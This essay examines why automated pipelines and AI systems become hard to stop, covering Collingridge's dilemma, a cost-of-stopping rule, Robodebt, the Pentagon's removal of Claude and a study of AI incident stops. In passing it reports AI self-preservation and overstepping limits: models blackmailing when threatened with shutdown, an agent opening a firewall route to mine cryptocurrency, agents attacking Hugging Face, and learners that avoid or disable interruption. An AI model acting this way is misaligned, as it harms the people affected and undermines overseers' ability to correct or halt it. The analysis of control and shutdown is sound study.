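The weaker tests count too many things as agents. Assuming that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees predicts its behavior very well, so it seems to pass Dennett's test, at least for somebody who doesn't know how it works. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) gives a formal way to interpret a machine as an agent that chooses actions with incomplete information. Under its definition, even a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation in which it influences its surroundings, although it can't actually do so.

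Markets are a harder case. If a city caps rents, landlords may charge separately for furniture, demand a large payment for the keys or stop repairing the stairs. These responses push the real cost of a flat back towards its old level, so the market seems to compensate for the obstacle. It therefore has at least some practical agency on the working definition. A sceptic can reply that each landlord acts for ordinary reasons, and that the market looks purposeful only because many people in the same position act alike.

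List argues that if we can't explain what something does without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to believe that it is one. This argument could separate firms from markets. Economists explain firms by giving them aims, and a profit-maximising firm may fit their picture of a rational chooser better than any human does. Students of international relations did much the same with the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Treating the pedestrians on a street as a single agent doesn't help explain what they do, and workers on strike act together without forming a new agent. Markets probably belong with these, since economists usually explain prices by the choices of firms and customers without giving the market aims of its own. Not everyone accepts the argument even for organised groups. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*,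 contrasts List and Pettit's account with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work on the evolution of human morality, and asks whether groups really exist.

The test in *Discovering Agents* can't determine by itself whether a pipeline is an agent, because the result depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller leaves out a decision but keeps its direct effects, the test will label those effects as decisions. For example, if a model of the housing market included rents but not landlords' decisions, the test could label the rents as decisions.

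Critch recommends looking for control loops beyond the actors people usually consider, rather than calling robust processes agents. He compares agent-based and process-based explanations to biology and chemistry, which both describe the human body without contradicting each other.

The practical sense of agency is enough for predicting and changing what a system does. An official who expects a capped rent to reappear as a furniture charge can write the cap to include furniture, without having to decide what a market is. The supermarket's manager could have kept the dairy's milk out of his shops by blocking the product instead of the supplier. To think of this, he needed to know that the ordering program would look for another way to fill the shelves, but not whether it had beliefs.

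### Who gets the blame

A more serious objection is that talk of agency can hide who is responsible. Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is something people attribute to each other and to things, in particular social settings, and that it makes no sense to measure how much of it a model has. They warn that AI companies have an incentive to persuade the public that their models are agents, because this can shift blame from the company to an opaque neural network. The retailer's chief executive could likewise blame the pipeline for an absurd order.

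List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from cases where blaming individuals is not enough. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, yet after long legal proceedings nobody was held responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. Holding the company itself responsible might have closed this gap. List limits this approach to groups that qualify as moral agents, which is a stricter requirement than having goals and acting on them.

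This limit partly answers Timaite and Castelle. The retailer's pipeline can't weigh moral reasons, so it can't take over anyone's responsibility, even if it passes every practical test of agency. The company is a much better candidate for bearing responsibility. List also holds that individuals can be responsible for what a group or an AI system does if they knowingly carried it out, authorised it or designed the arrangement behind it. Perhaps nobody at the retailer knowingly carried out an absurd order on the day it was placed, but somebody approved the €5,000 limit and somebody connected the forecast to the orders.

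List would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its makers had built it to act as a moral agent, or if an arrangement transferred liability to someone else. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that the demand for moral AI is too onerous, and that a transfer of liability can fill the gap in responsibility only where independent reasons already exist to hold a group responsible. If so, the retailer couldn't solve its problem just by naming someone in a contract.

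Philosophers haven't settled what to say about groups that include both people and AI systems. David Storrs-Fox opened the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's 2025 workshop, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, with a talk on whether such a group can be blameworthy. Until there is an answer, it seems safer to say "the pipeline rerouted the order" when predicting what will happen next, and to name the people who set up the pipeline when asking who is responsible.

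### Unintended goals inside one model

LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* also concerns agency that nobody designed, but within a single trained model. LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer ways to build AI, uses the term "implicit agency" for agent-like behaviour that emerges in an AI system without anyone having designed it. Explicit agency is visible in how engineers build a product, for example when they put a model in a loop that prompts it to keep acting until the task is done.

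LawZero traces implicit agency to two stages of training. A model first learns to imitate human writing, which is full of people pursuing goals, including bad goals and staying alive. Reinforcement learning then makes the model act more like a coherent agent that plans how to reach its goals.

LawZero cites an example from real use. In a December 2025 preprint, Alibaba researchers reported that one of their AI agents had opened a way out through the company's firewall and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency. LawZero also cites an Anthropic experiment in which models from several companies controlled a fictitious firm's email and resorted to blackmail when threatened with shutdown. It acknowledges that the experiment was contrived in places and that Claude stopped blackmailing when the researchers told it to put ethical principles first. LawZero is developing an alternative kind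 of AI, so it has a stake in the claim that the fault lies in how companies train today's models.

None of this is necessary in the retailer's pipeline. Its forecasting model has no wish to survive, and the rule about the next supplier works as intended. The unplanned behaviour comes from the connections between the pipeline's parts. In principle, replacing the models could distinguish the two kinds of agency. If a pipeline keeps rerouting orders after the company has replaced every model in it with one from a different developer, the cause is probably in the rules and connections, and retraining a model won't help. If the rerouting stops, the old models are the more likely cause. The test is less conclusive if the new models were trained similarly, because they may have the same tendencies. The two kinds can also occur together, as may have happened with the OpenAI agents of July 2026, which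 were persistent individually and achieved more as a group.

### Where the argument depends on agency

Much of the argument about pipelines doesn't depend on agency. Managers automate one task at a time, and their staff forget how to do the old work, whether or not the resulting pipeline compensates for anything.

Competition requires only persistence, meaning that the process continues when some participants drop out or change their minds. Customers and rival firms form the loop that maintains it. Nothing in the loop has to hold a belief or revise a plan, and an economist could describe the whole process without using the word "agent".

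The claim that partial measures fail depends on practical agency. If the supermarket's ordering program had stopped buying when the manager blocked a supplier, the block would have been enough. Because the program compensated through other routes, he needed a measure that covered those too, such as blocking the product. Without one, he could only put up with the program or switch it off.

The stronger claim, that a pipeline will find ways around obstacles its builders never thought of, holds only if the pipeline can adapt in the way Kenton and colleagues test for. The retailer's programs can't do this without their staff. A manager who wants to stop the ordering program from buying saucepans can read its list of suppliers and block every name on it. If the company replaces the program with an AI agent and tells it to keep the shelves full, the manager may not have a list of suppliers to block.

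## How dependence raises the cost of stopping

A manager at the kitchen retailer who has no list of suppliers to block can still switch the ordering system off with one click. In the system's first month, the buyers still have their spreadsheets and their contacts at the suppliers, so they can go back to ordering by hand the next morning. Three years later, most of the buyers have left, the suppliers accept orders only through the automatic connection, and the company has rented out the part of the warehouse where it used to keep spare stock. Switching the system off is still just as easy, but the retailer will then run out of saucepans within days.

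*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes an organisation that keeps the legal authority and physical access it needs to stop a system, but finds stopping harder and harder because it has no workable alternative.

### Knowing too late

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In his words, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted on the blog Technology Liberation Front, 2018). People can change a new technology cheaply, but they don't yet know enough about its harms to justify the effort. Once the harms are obvious, change is slow and expensive.

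A pipeline becomes harder to stop partly because other people make plans that depend on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, attributes the late loss of control to groups that form around a technology and have an interest in its continuing. At the retailer, these might include a software vendor with an annual contract, suppliers who have dismissed their own sales staff, and a finance director who has promised the savings to shareholders. If each asks for a few more months, that is enough to keep the chain running, even if none of them defends all of it.

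Collingridge called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its "control cost". He argued that technologies are hard to correct if they take a long time to build, come in large units, tie up a lot of capital or depend on specialised infrastructure. His examples included nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite his dilemma much more often than they engage with the rest of his work, including this account.

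The retailer's four programs had none of these features when the company bought them. Each was small and quick to install, and the company could have cancelled any of them within a month. They became hard to remove because of what the company later got rid of, so checking them against Collingridge's list at purchase would not have revealed the problem.

He also described how a technology can create the need for itself. Energy planners assumed, to be safe, that demand for electricity would grow, and they built power stations to match. Consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply, demand grew, and the forecast looked correct. The retailer might similarly buy faster software to run a sale every day. If customers get used to daily sales, the retailer will no longer be able to run its shop without the software.

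Some of Collingridge's critics argue that he separates technology from society too neatly, and that there is a middle period when people can still work out what a technology should do. A pipeline should have a long middle period, since it grows one step at a time and the company can learn from each step. The retailer didn't make much use of this period because nobody there was reviewing the whole chain.

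### Operators who no longer operate

Even a company that keeps its staff may lose their skills. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines this problem in industrial plants and aircraft, where operators mostly watch an automatic system but must take over when it fails. An experienced operator changes a plant's output with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and makes the output swing above and below the target. These skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching may perform like a beginner. Taking over after something has gone wrong also requires more skill than usual.

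An operator who steps in only when an alarm sounds will also know less about the state of the plant. Operators who ran a process by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

Bainbridge noticed that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. Practical agency has this side effect too. If the supermarket's dairies go out of business one after another, the ordering program keeps finding new ones and the shelves stay full. The manager may not learn of the problem until the last supplier on the list has failed and a human buyer would have nobody left to call.

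A company can also lose the skill long after it automates. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on former manual operators, whose successors would never have run the process by hand. Stopping could therefore become much harder in the year a company's older staff retire, even if the software hasn't changed. Practice can slow this loss, but Bainbridge pointed out that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on training, which is hard to justify to a finance director.

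She recommended shutting a process down automatically when doing so is simple and cheap. An aircraft in the air is different because somebody has to keep it flying. The retailer is somewhere in between, since it can go without new orders for a day but not for two months. Her evidence came mainly from control rooms and cockpits, and a new buyer can presumably learn to order stock faster than a new operator can learn to run a chemical plant.

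### A stopping rule

A simple rule shows how these losses affect the decision. It is only an illustration, and all the numbers are invented. Let $h$ be the harm a system does per day and $T$ the number of days the harm would continue if nobody stopped it. Stopping has a one-off cost $F$, for example in cancelled contracts, plus a loss $\ell$ for each of the $R$ days the company needs to restore a fallback, meaning a tested way of doing the work without the system. It makes sense to stop if

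$$hT > F + \ell R.$$

Suppose a fault in the retailer's programs causes €1 million of harm a day, and the engineers need 30 days to repair it while the programs keep running.

| | Harm avoided (€ million) | Cost of stopping (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers still on the staff | 1 × 30 = 30 | 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 |
| Buyers gone | 1 × 30 = 30 | 1 + 2 × 60 = 121 |

While the buyers are still at the company, stopping the programs prevents far more harm than it costs (30 against 6). Once they have left, the company loses more each day without the programs and needs longer to find another way to order. Stopping then costs four times as much as the harm it would prevent, even though the hazard is the same.

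The effects of the two changes multiply. If only the daily loss had risen, from €0.5 million to €2 million, stopping would cost €21 million and would still be the right choice. If only the time had risen, from 10 days to 60, stopping would cost €31 million, almost the same as continuing.

The rule also makes Collingridge's dilemma slightly less severe. Suppose the manager thinks the fault is real with probability $p$, so that the expected harm is $phT$. While the buyers are still there, she should stop the programs if $p$ is above 20%. Stopping costs little at that stage, so a reasonable suspicion is enough and she doesn't need to foresee the harm in detail. After the buyers have gone, the rule doesn't justify stopping even if she is certain that the fault is real.

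But a manager can also misuse the rule by underestimating $T$. If the engineers promise every month that the repair will take another 30 days, she compares 30 with 121 each time and decides not to stop. After five months the harm has reached €150 million, which is more than stopping at the start would have cost.

A harmful system can also keep running because much of the harm falls on people outside the company. If customers bear four fifths of the harm and the company counts only its own fifth, the harm it counts drops from 30 to 6. Stopping and continuing then come out equal, even if the company has kept all its buyers.

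### Savings already in the budget

From 2015, an Australian government scheme that became known as Robodebt claimed back money from people who had received welfare payments. The scheme relied heavily on "income averaging" to work out what people had been entitled to, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, the country's banking regulator. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and lived on benefits. Averaging spreads her pay over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight when she was earning nothing, and she gets a demand to repay benefits she was entitled to.

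The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated how the scheme had lasted so long. The government began a pilot in April 2015. According to APRA, the scheme was already under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government didn't stop using averaging as the sole basis for debts until November 2019.

Robodebt raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business. That averages roughly A$1.1 million a day, although the daily amounts varied a great deal. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, issued by a government whose political opponents had run the scheme, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. According to the statement, the scheme ended only in 2020, after the Federal Court had found it unlawful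 in late 2019.

Money was a clearer obstacle to stopping Robodebt than dependence in Bainbridge's sense, which doesn't seem to have been the main one. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, Cabinet had adopted the scheme as a Budget measure. The government was therefore already counting on the savings, and a minister who stopped the scheme would have had to find them elsewhere. Each month of operation also added to what the government would have to repay, so the one-off cost $F$ in the stopping rule grew while the harm continued. In 2020 the government announced refunds of A$721 million.

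The harm fell on the people who received the demands, and very little of it showed up in the government's accounts until the court case. Robodebt fits Collingridge's dilemma less well than one might expect, because people had raised concerns about its legality before Cabinet adopted it, when it was still easy to change. The Commission's report explores how those concerns came to be put aside.

### Replacing Claude during a war

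The American military depended on Anthropic's Claude in a more practical way. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave his department six months to stop using it, after Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that commanders then received a written order to remove the company's products within 180 days. The department's chief information officer would consider exemptions only for critical work with "no viable alternative".

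The case is better evidence of how long a large organisation needs to find a replacement than of how it weighs harm, because the dispute was about contract terms, not a malfunction. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) quotes Joe Saunders, the head of a government contractor, as saying that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Palantir, which runs the military's targeting and intelligence platform Maven, had built many of its workflows with Claude and would have to rebuild parts of its software. Some staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel. They could still do this because the government had been using Claude only since 2024. Bainbridge would expect the next generation of analysts to lack this sort of skill.

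The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, conceded in an interview that Anthropic's AI was "not just Outlook where you could delete it from your desktop". In September, he told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the Maven work had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

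Other insiders disagreed. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a reprint of a BBC report, cites several people who said the department was still using Claude in the last days of September, including for operations against Iran, and that Claude was embedded in Maven. The department said on 5 October that it had stopped. The removal took a little over seven months, about five weeks longer than Hegseth had allowed.

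Dependence probably explains much of the delay. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, told the BBC that it showed such systems are "not just plug and play". Some people were also delaying on purpose. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to go slowly because they expected the two sides to settle, and some Pentagon staff thought Claude was better than its rivals. The legal position was also uncertain. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* notes that on 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude the company, only ten days before the department announced that it had finished.

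Seven months is also much less than Saunders had predicted, though it isn't clear how much of the usual certification the replacements went through. The Pentagon had signed contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI, so it could buy a substitute instead of building one. Michael said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster, though he had every reason to say so. He also said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, because that model might have fallen behind its rivals. That point holds whoever was right about Anthropic.

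### Users who want it back

Users' attachment to a system can reverse a decision to stop it, even when a replacement is ready. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, an older model, from ChatGPT. Many users protested. Some had built their working routines around GPT-4o, and others missed its warm manner and described it as a companion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the next day that paying subscribers would get it back, and OpenAI restored it for them within a week.

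Most of these users could still do their work, because the successor was available in the same app, but OpenAI risked losing their goodwill and subscriptions. Their attachment to GPT-4o delayed its retirement by about six months. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, when by its own count only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

OpenAI had removed the model to simplify its product, so the episode doesn't show that users could have forced it to keep a model it considered dangerous. Earlier, in April 2025, an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and OpenAI began to withdraw it after three days. It could act quickly because it still had the previous version.

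### Systems that companies did abandon

Companies do give up automated systems, sometimes at great expense. Zillow, an American property website, had been buying and reselling houses, using software to estimate their value. In November 2021 it announced it would close this business. It wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million for the third quarter and cut about a quarter of its staff. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said house prices had proved far less predictable than the company expected.

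The stopping rule fits this decision well. Zillow bore the losses itself, so it had no reason to ignore them. Its original business of listing and advertising houses could continue without the buying operation, and home sellers could use an estate agent or one of Zillow's competitors. Stopping still took several more quarters, because Zillow had thousands of houses left to sell.

A system is easiest to stop before anyone relies on it. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, warn against drawing much reassurance from these cases, since neither model had been available long enough for customers to build anything important on it. They expect developers to become more reluctant to withdraw models as they are used for more sensitive work, where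 a shutdown could cause economic damage or even deaths.

They therefore recommend preparing smaller measures, such as blocking particular users, limiting the number of requests or turning off one capability. A developer might cut off most customers but keep the service running for hospitals and power companies. This lowers the daily loss, $\ell$, so less harm is needed to justify acting. These measures work only while the developer controls access to the model, which ends once other people have their own copies.

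Competing suppliers reduce the other factor, the time it takes to replace the system. Suppose the retailer's buyers have left and each day without the ordering programs costs €2 million, but a rival vendor can install a working replacement in 10 days. The cost of stopping falls from €121 million to €21 million, which is worth paying to avoid €30 million of harm. A company that uses common data formats and keeps a second vendor under contract may need much less than two months to replace its system, even if nobody on its staff could place an order by hand.

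This helps only if the fault is in the part the company replaces. When the Pentagon removed Claude, Maven kept running on other models, and the officers who used it came to depend on those instead. A new vendor's program would likewise take the old one's place in the retailer's feedback loop.

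## What a stop requires when control is divided

Suppose the retailer's chief executive has weighed the costs and decided to stop the loop. She still has to work out which program to switch off first, who is allowed to do it, and what to do about the orders already on their way. The legal scholar Perez argues in *The Law of Stop* that a stop depends on arrangements like these as well as on a switch. He asks four questions about them: what somebody can halt and with what side effects, who may halt it, what evidence justifies halting it, and whose knowledge counts in the decision.

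### From escalators to AI agents

Perez starts with the red button beside an escalator, where all four answers are simple. The button halts the steps at once, usually without hurting anyone. Anybody may press it, and nobody needs training to see that a person is in trouble. Even so, people may not use it. On 27 February 2026 Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button beside them. A transit employee stopped the escalator, and McCluskey died ten days later. Pressing the button needlessly is also dangerous, and Washington's transit authority once did not publicise its escalator buttons because it feared pranksters would make riders fall.

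A chemical plant is harder to stop, because a sudden halt can release the heat, pressure or toxic gas that the running process controls. Trained operators therefore shut it down in a set order. A similar problem caused a railway disaster in Quebec in July 2013. An engineer had parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope, relying partly on air brakes to hold it. When a locomotive caught fire that night, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions required. With no engine running to supply the air brakes, their pressure leaked away. The train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

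On a railway, stopping one train also changes what is safe for the others. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, the guard of a stalled train had to walk back at least three quarters of a mile and lay small explosive charges on the rails to warn the next driver. Today, a passenger who pulls the alarm between stations only sends a message, and the driver decides where to stop. This keeps people from getting stuck in tunnels, but it relies on somebody answering. When smoke filled a London Underground carriage at Holland Park in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm and saw no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

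The fourth type is agentic AI, where the work is spread across models, tools, cloud services and the firms that run them.

| | What a stop can halt | Who may stop it | Evidence | Whose knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | The steps, at once | Anyone present | A visible danger | Anyone's |
| Process plant | The process, in a set order | Trained operators, regulators, courts | Thresholds set in advance | Experts' and officials' |
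| Railway | One train, with effects on others | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers act | Rules for each role | Passengers' and staff's |
| Agentic AI | One part at a time | Developer, deployer and infrastructure operator, each for its own part | Mostly the firm's own judgement | Divided among developer, deployer and user |

Perez adds that, unlike the other three, a capable agentic AI system may work out how people intend to stop it and act to prevent them. The pipeline argument depends only on control being divided, not on any single model resisting shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds only limited evidence of such resistance so far.

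### Halting the retailer's pipeline

The retailer's four programs don't model anybody's intentions, so stopping them is more like shutting down a plant or halting a train. Suppose the ordering program places €50,000 of orders a day, and the money for each order leaves the bank seven days later. When the chief executive switches the program off, the company still owes

$$7 \times €50{,}000 = €350{,}000$$

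for orders it has already placed. In general the sum is the daily value of the orders multiplied by the delay between order and payment, and a faster switch doesn't reduce it. The suppliers go on delivering. The finance program goes on paying, because each invoice matches an order and a delivery note. The pricing program goes on changing prices, and the contract with the software vendor runs until the end of the year.

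She can't cancel the orders that haven't shipped yet, because the suppliers deal with the retailer only through the automatic connection, which belongs to the program she has just switched off. If she stops the finance program first, the retailer starts paying late while the ordering program keeps adding to the bill. A better sequence is to block new orders, send the cancellations, pay for what has arrived, and only then switch off the connection. Somebody has to know all this beforehand, but each department head knows only about a quarter of it.

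If the retailer has replaced the ordering program with an AI agent, there are more places to intervene. Perez lists six and explains why none is enough. Stopping the model prevents new instructions, but earlier ones may still go through. If somebody cuts off one of the agent's tools, the program around the model may switch to another. Shutting down the server that runs this program leaves the model available to everyone else, and the program can start again on a different machine. Shutting down the model's servers leaves the program running and doesn't cancel the requests it has already sent. The last two places are the processors and the electricity supply. Cutting the power doesn't recall a message or a payment, and it may destroy the records of what the agent did.

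Different firms usually control these points. The retailer might control the agent's tools, a cloud company the server, and an AI developer the model. Perez adds that the OpenAI incident revealed another place to intervene, the channel the agents used to communicate.

Several people have the authority to stop part of the pipeline. Each department head can halt one program. The chief executive can halt all four, but she can't order a supplier to turn a lorry around.

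The evidence is no easier to agree on, because each department's own figures may look good while the warehouse fills up. A warehouse worker who can no longer get a trolley down the aisle may see the problem most clearly, but nobody has asked him. California addressed this problem in its oil refineries after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. The state required employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown because of a process safety hazard, and to let the qualified operator in charge order one.

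When agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company detected the intrusion and locked them out before it knew where they came from, but it could not stop them from running elsewhere. OpenAI had the means to stop them, but it had not yet traced the attack to its own agents.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A month earlier, the American government had ordered a partial stop that became a complete one. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, with automatic filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted.

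Three days after the release, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and gave no details of the national security concern behind it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

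The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably verify in real time which users were American and which were foreign, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. The side effects of the stop therefore depended on a technical detail unrelated to the danger.

Anthropic could clearly cut off access. The other three questions were in dispute. The government pointed to a demonstrated way around the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models could do similar things, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process based on technical facts. The government had used export controls because no American AI law gives anyone the power to halt a running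 system. Perez thinks the dispute was mainly about whose knowledge should decide whether the model was safe.

By 26 June the government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated method, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 was back worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) describes the result as a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

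Aviation has a more settled way of ending a stop. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 without setting a date for its return. Twenty months later it lifted the ban and listed the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again. Anthropic and the government had to work out their own conditions for ending the stop while the models were offline.

The case is evidence that governments and companies can stop a leading AI model. But this stop was fairly easy, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and customers could switch to Anthropic's other models. A pipeline with a backup model could have kept running that Friday night, as Maven did after the Pentagon removed Claude.

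### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez looked for a broader answer in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify 1,400 incidents. He resolved their disagreements partly by fixed rules and partly by judging cases himself. He then removed 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

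Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these incidents, or about 80%. In one of them, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry that its cameras had not distinguished from the bright sky, killing the driver. Of the 241 stops in the other incidents, companies and other private organisations made 76, government agencies or executives ordered 58, courts were responsible for 41, and platforms or cloud providers for 34. Built-in technical mechanisms, the closest thing to a kill switch, stopped the system in only 32.

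A stop in this count can come very late. Perez includes Robodebt among the court-ordered stops, although the scheme had run for more than four years and the government had abandoned the method before the court ruled. The line between a stop and no stop can also be unclear. When a security robot ran into a small child in a Californian shopping mall, the mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez counts this as no stop because the harm was already complete. Yet he counts Uber's suspension of its driverless tests as a stop, although it came after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian.

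For the 972 incidents without a stop, Perez asked whether somebody could have stopped the system. In 340 a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632 a stop was possible, but the authority was missing in 506 cases and the technology in 126. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending, is an example of missing authority. Journalists and litigants documented its errors and racial skew, and switching it off would have been technically simple, but no institution had the job of suspending it. Perez did not judge a stop impossible in principle in any of the 1,213 incidents.

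The pattern changes with a system's autonomy. He calls a system agentic if it pursues an objective over several steps with limited supervision, and assistive if it helps a person make a decision. The whole table can be calculated from his published totals, including how often people did not use an available stop.

| | Non-agentic | Assistive | Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 155 | 48 | 38 |
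| Stop available but unused | 190 | 103 | 47 |
| Stop possible, authority missing | 467 | 34 | 5 |
| Stop possible, technology missing | 71 | 25 | 30 |
| All incidents | 883 | 210 | 120 |

Nobody could have stopped the agentic system in 35 incidents, and in 30 of those the missing element was technology. More often, in 47 incidents, somebody could have stopped the system and didn't. These cases may therefore resemble the Davis station escalator more than a machine without a stop button. The figure of 47 is probably somewhat too high, because Perez put many disputed cases in the "available but unused" category when no other rule applied.

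People nevertheless stopped agentic systems in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for non-agentic tools. The difference remains when Perez accounts for the type of harm, but he can't tell whether institutions are warier of autonomous machines or these machines are more dangerous. Licensing may also contribute. California could suspend Pony.ai's permit in 2021 because the driverless-car company needed one to test on public roads, whereas a shop doesn't need a permit to let an agent order stock.

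### How much the incidents say about pipelines

The database contains only incidents that somebody reported. If a clerk notices a bad order and cancels it within a minute, the incident is unlikely to be included, so the study probably makes stops look rarer than they are. The database also covers mostly recent and visible harms, such as deepfakes and misinformation, which may not resemble quieter failures inside companies.

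The two coders agreed on 80% of the 1,213 incidents when judging whether and how a stop had occurred, but on only 60% when judging whether one had been feasible. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.46 and 0.32 respectively, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, although this scale tends to give low scores when most cases fall into one category. They agreed less on how autonomous a system was than on what had stopped it. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed the coding of five.

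The finding that nobody stopped the system in most incidents is fairly reliable, since it held for 83% of the 677 incidents that both models coded identically. The count of 506 cases of missing authority is much less reliable. Perez instructed the coders to treat harms from AI-generated content on platforms as cases of missing authority, on the grounds that the main thing missing was a legal duty to take the content down. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 cases. Someone who thinks the main problem is that no filter can reliably catch deepfakes would classify many of those cases differently.

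The study supports the claim that people rarely stop harmful AI systems. It counts against the stronger claim that nobody can stop them, since Perez judged no case impossible to stop. But his test for impossibility is very strict, because a stop counts as possible if somebody could have built the missing technology or if a law could have supplied the missing authority. The pipeline argument requires only that stopping be hard, and the coding didn't measure the effort or losses a stop would have involved.

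Long pipelines also rarely appear in the data. Agentic systems account for a tenth of the incidents, and two thirds of those involve physical harm. Of the 30 agentic systems that lacked the technology to be stopped, 15 were vehicles, eight were robots, and only six were software agents. The database snapshot dates from May 2026, so it doesn't include the attack on Hugging Face. A warehouse that slowly fills with saucepans is much less likely to be reported and recorded as an incident than a robot that hits a child, even if four programs and thirty suppliers helped to fill the warehouse.

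Perez found only two cases of a system resisting a stop. In 2022 a driverless Cruise taxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, though the case was coded as one in which a built-in mechanism did halt the car. In 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began raising the same political topic in answers to unrelated questions, and its operators' first attempts to correct it failed.

### Programs that learn from being stopped

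A program that learns can react to a stop in a way the retailer's fixed rules can't. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, examines this problem using the example of a robot that can sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside. The carrying is more valuable, but when it rains, a person has to interrupt the robot and bring it inside.

Suppose a finished trip outdoors is worth 10, an interrupted trip is worth 0, and sorting boxes indoors is worth 6. If a person interrupts a fraction $q$ of the trips, going outdoors is worth $10(1-q)$ on average. Once $q$ exceeds 0.4, a robot that learns from this average will stay indoors even on dry days. It has learned to avoid a useful job because of interruptions that were meant to protect it. A different robot might learn to disable the button, or to provoke interruptions if they brought a high reward.

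A learner is safely interruptible if interruptions don't change what it eventually learns to do when nobody interrupts it. Orseau and Armstrong showed that Q-learning, a common method, already has this property. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how good each action $a$ is in each situation $s$. After receiving a reward $r$ and arriving in a new situation $s'$, it updates the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right].$$

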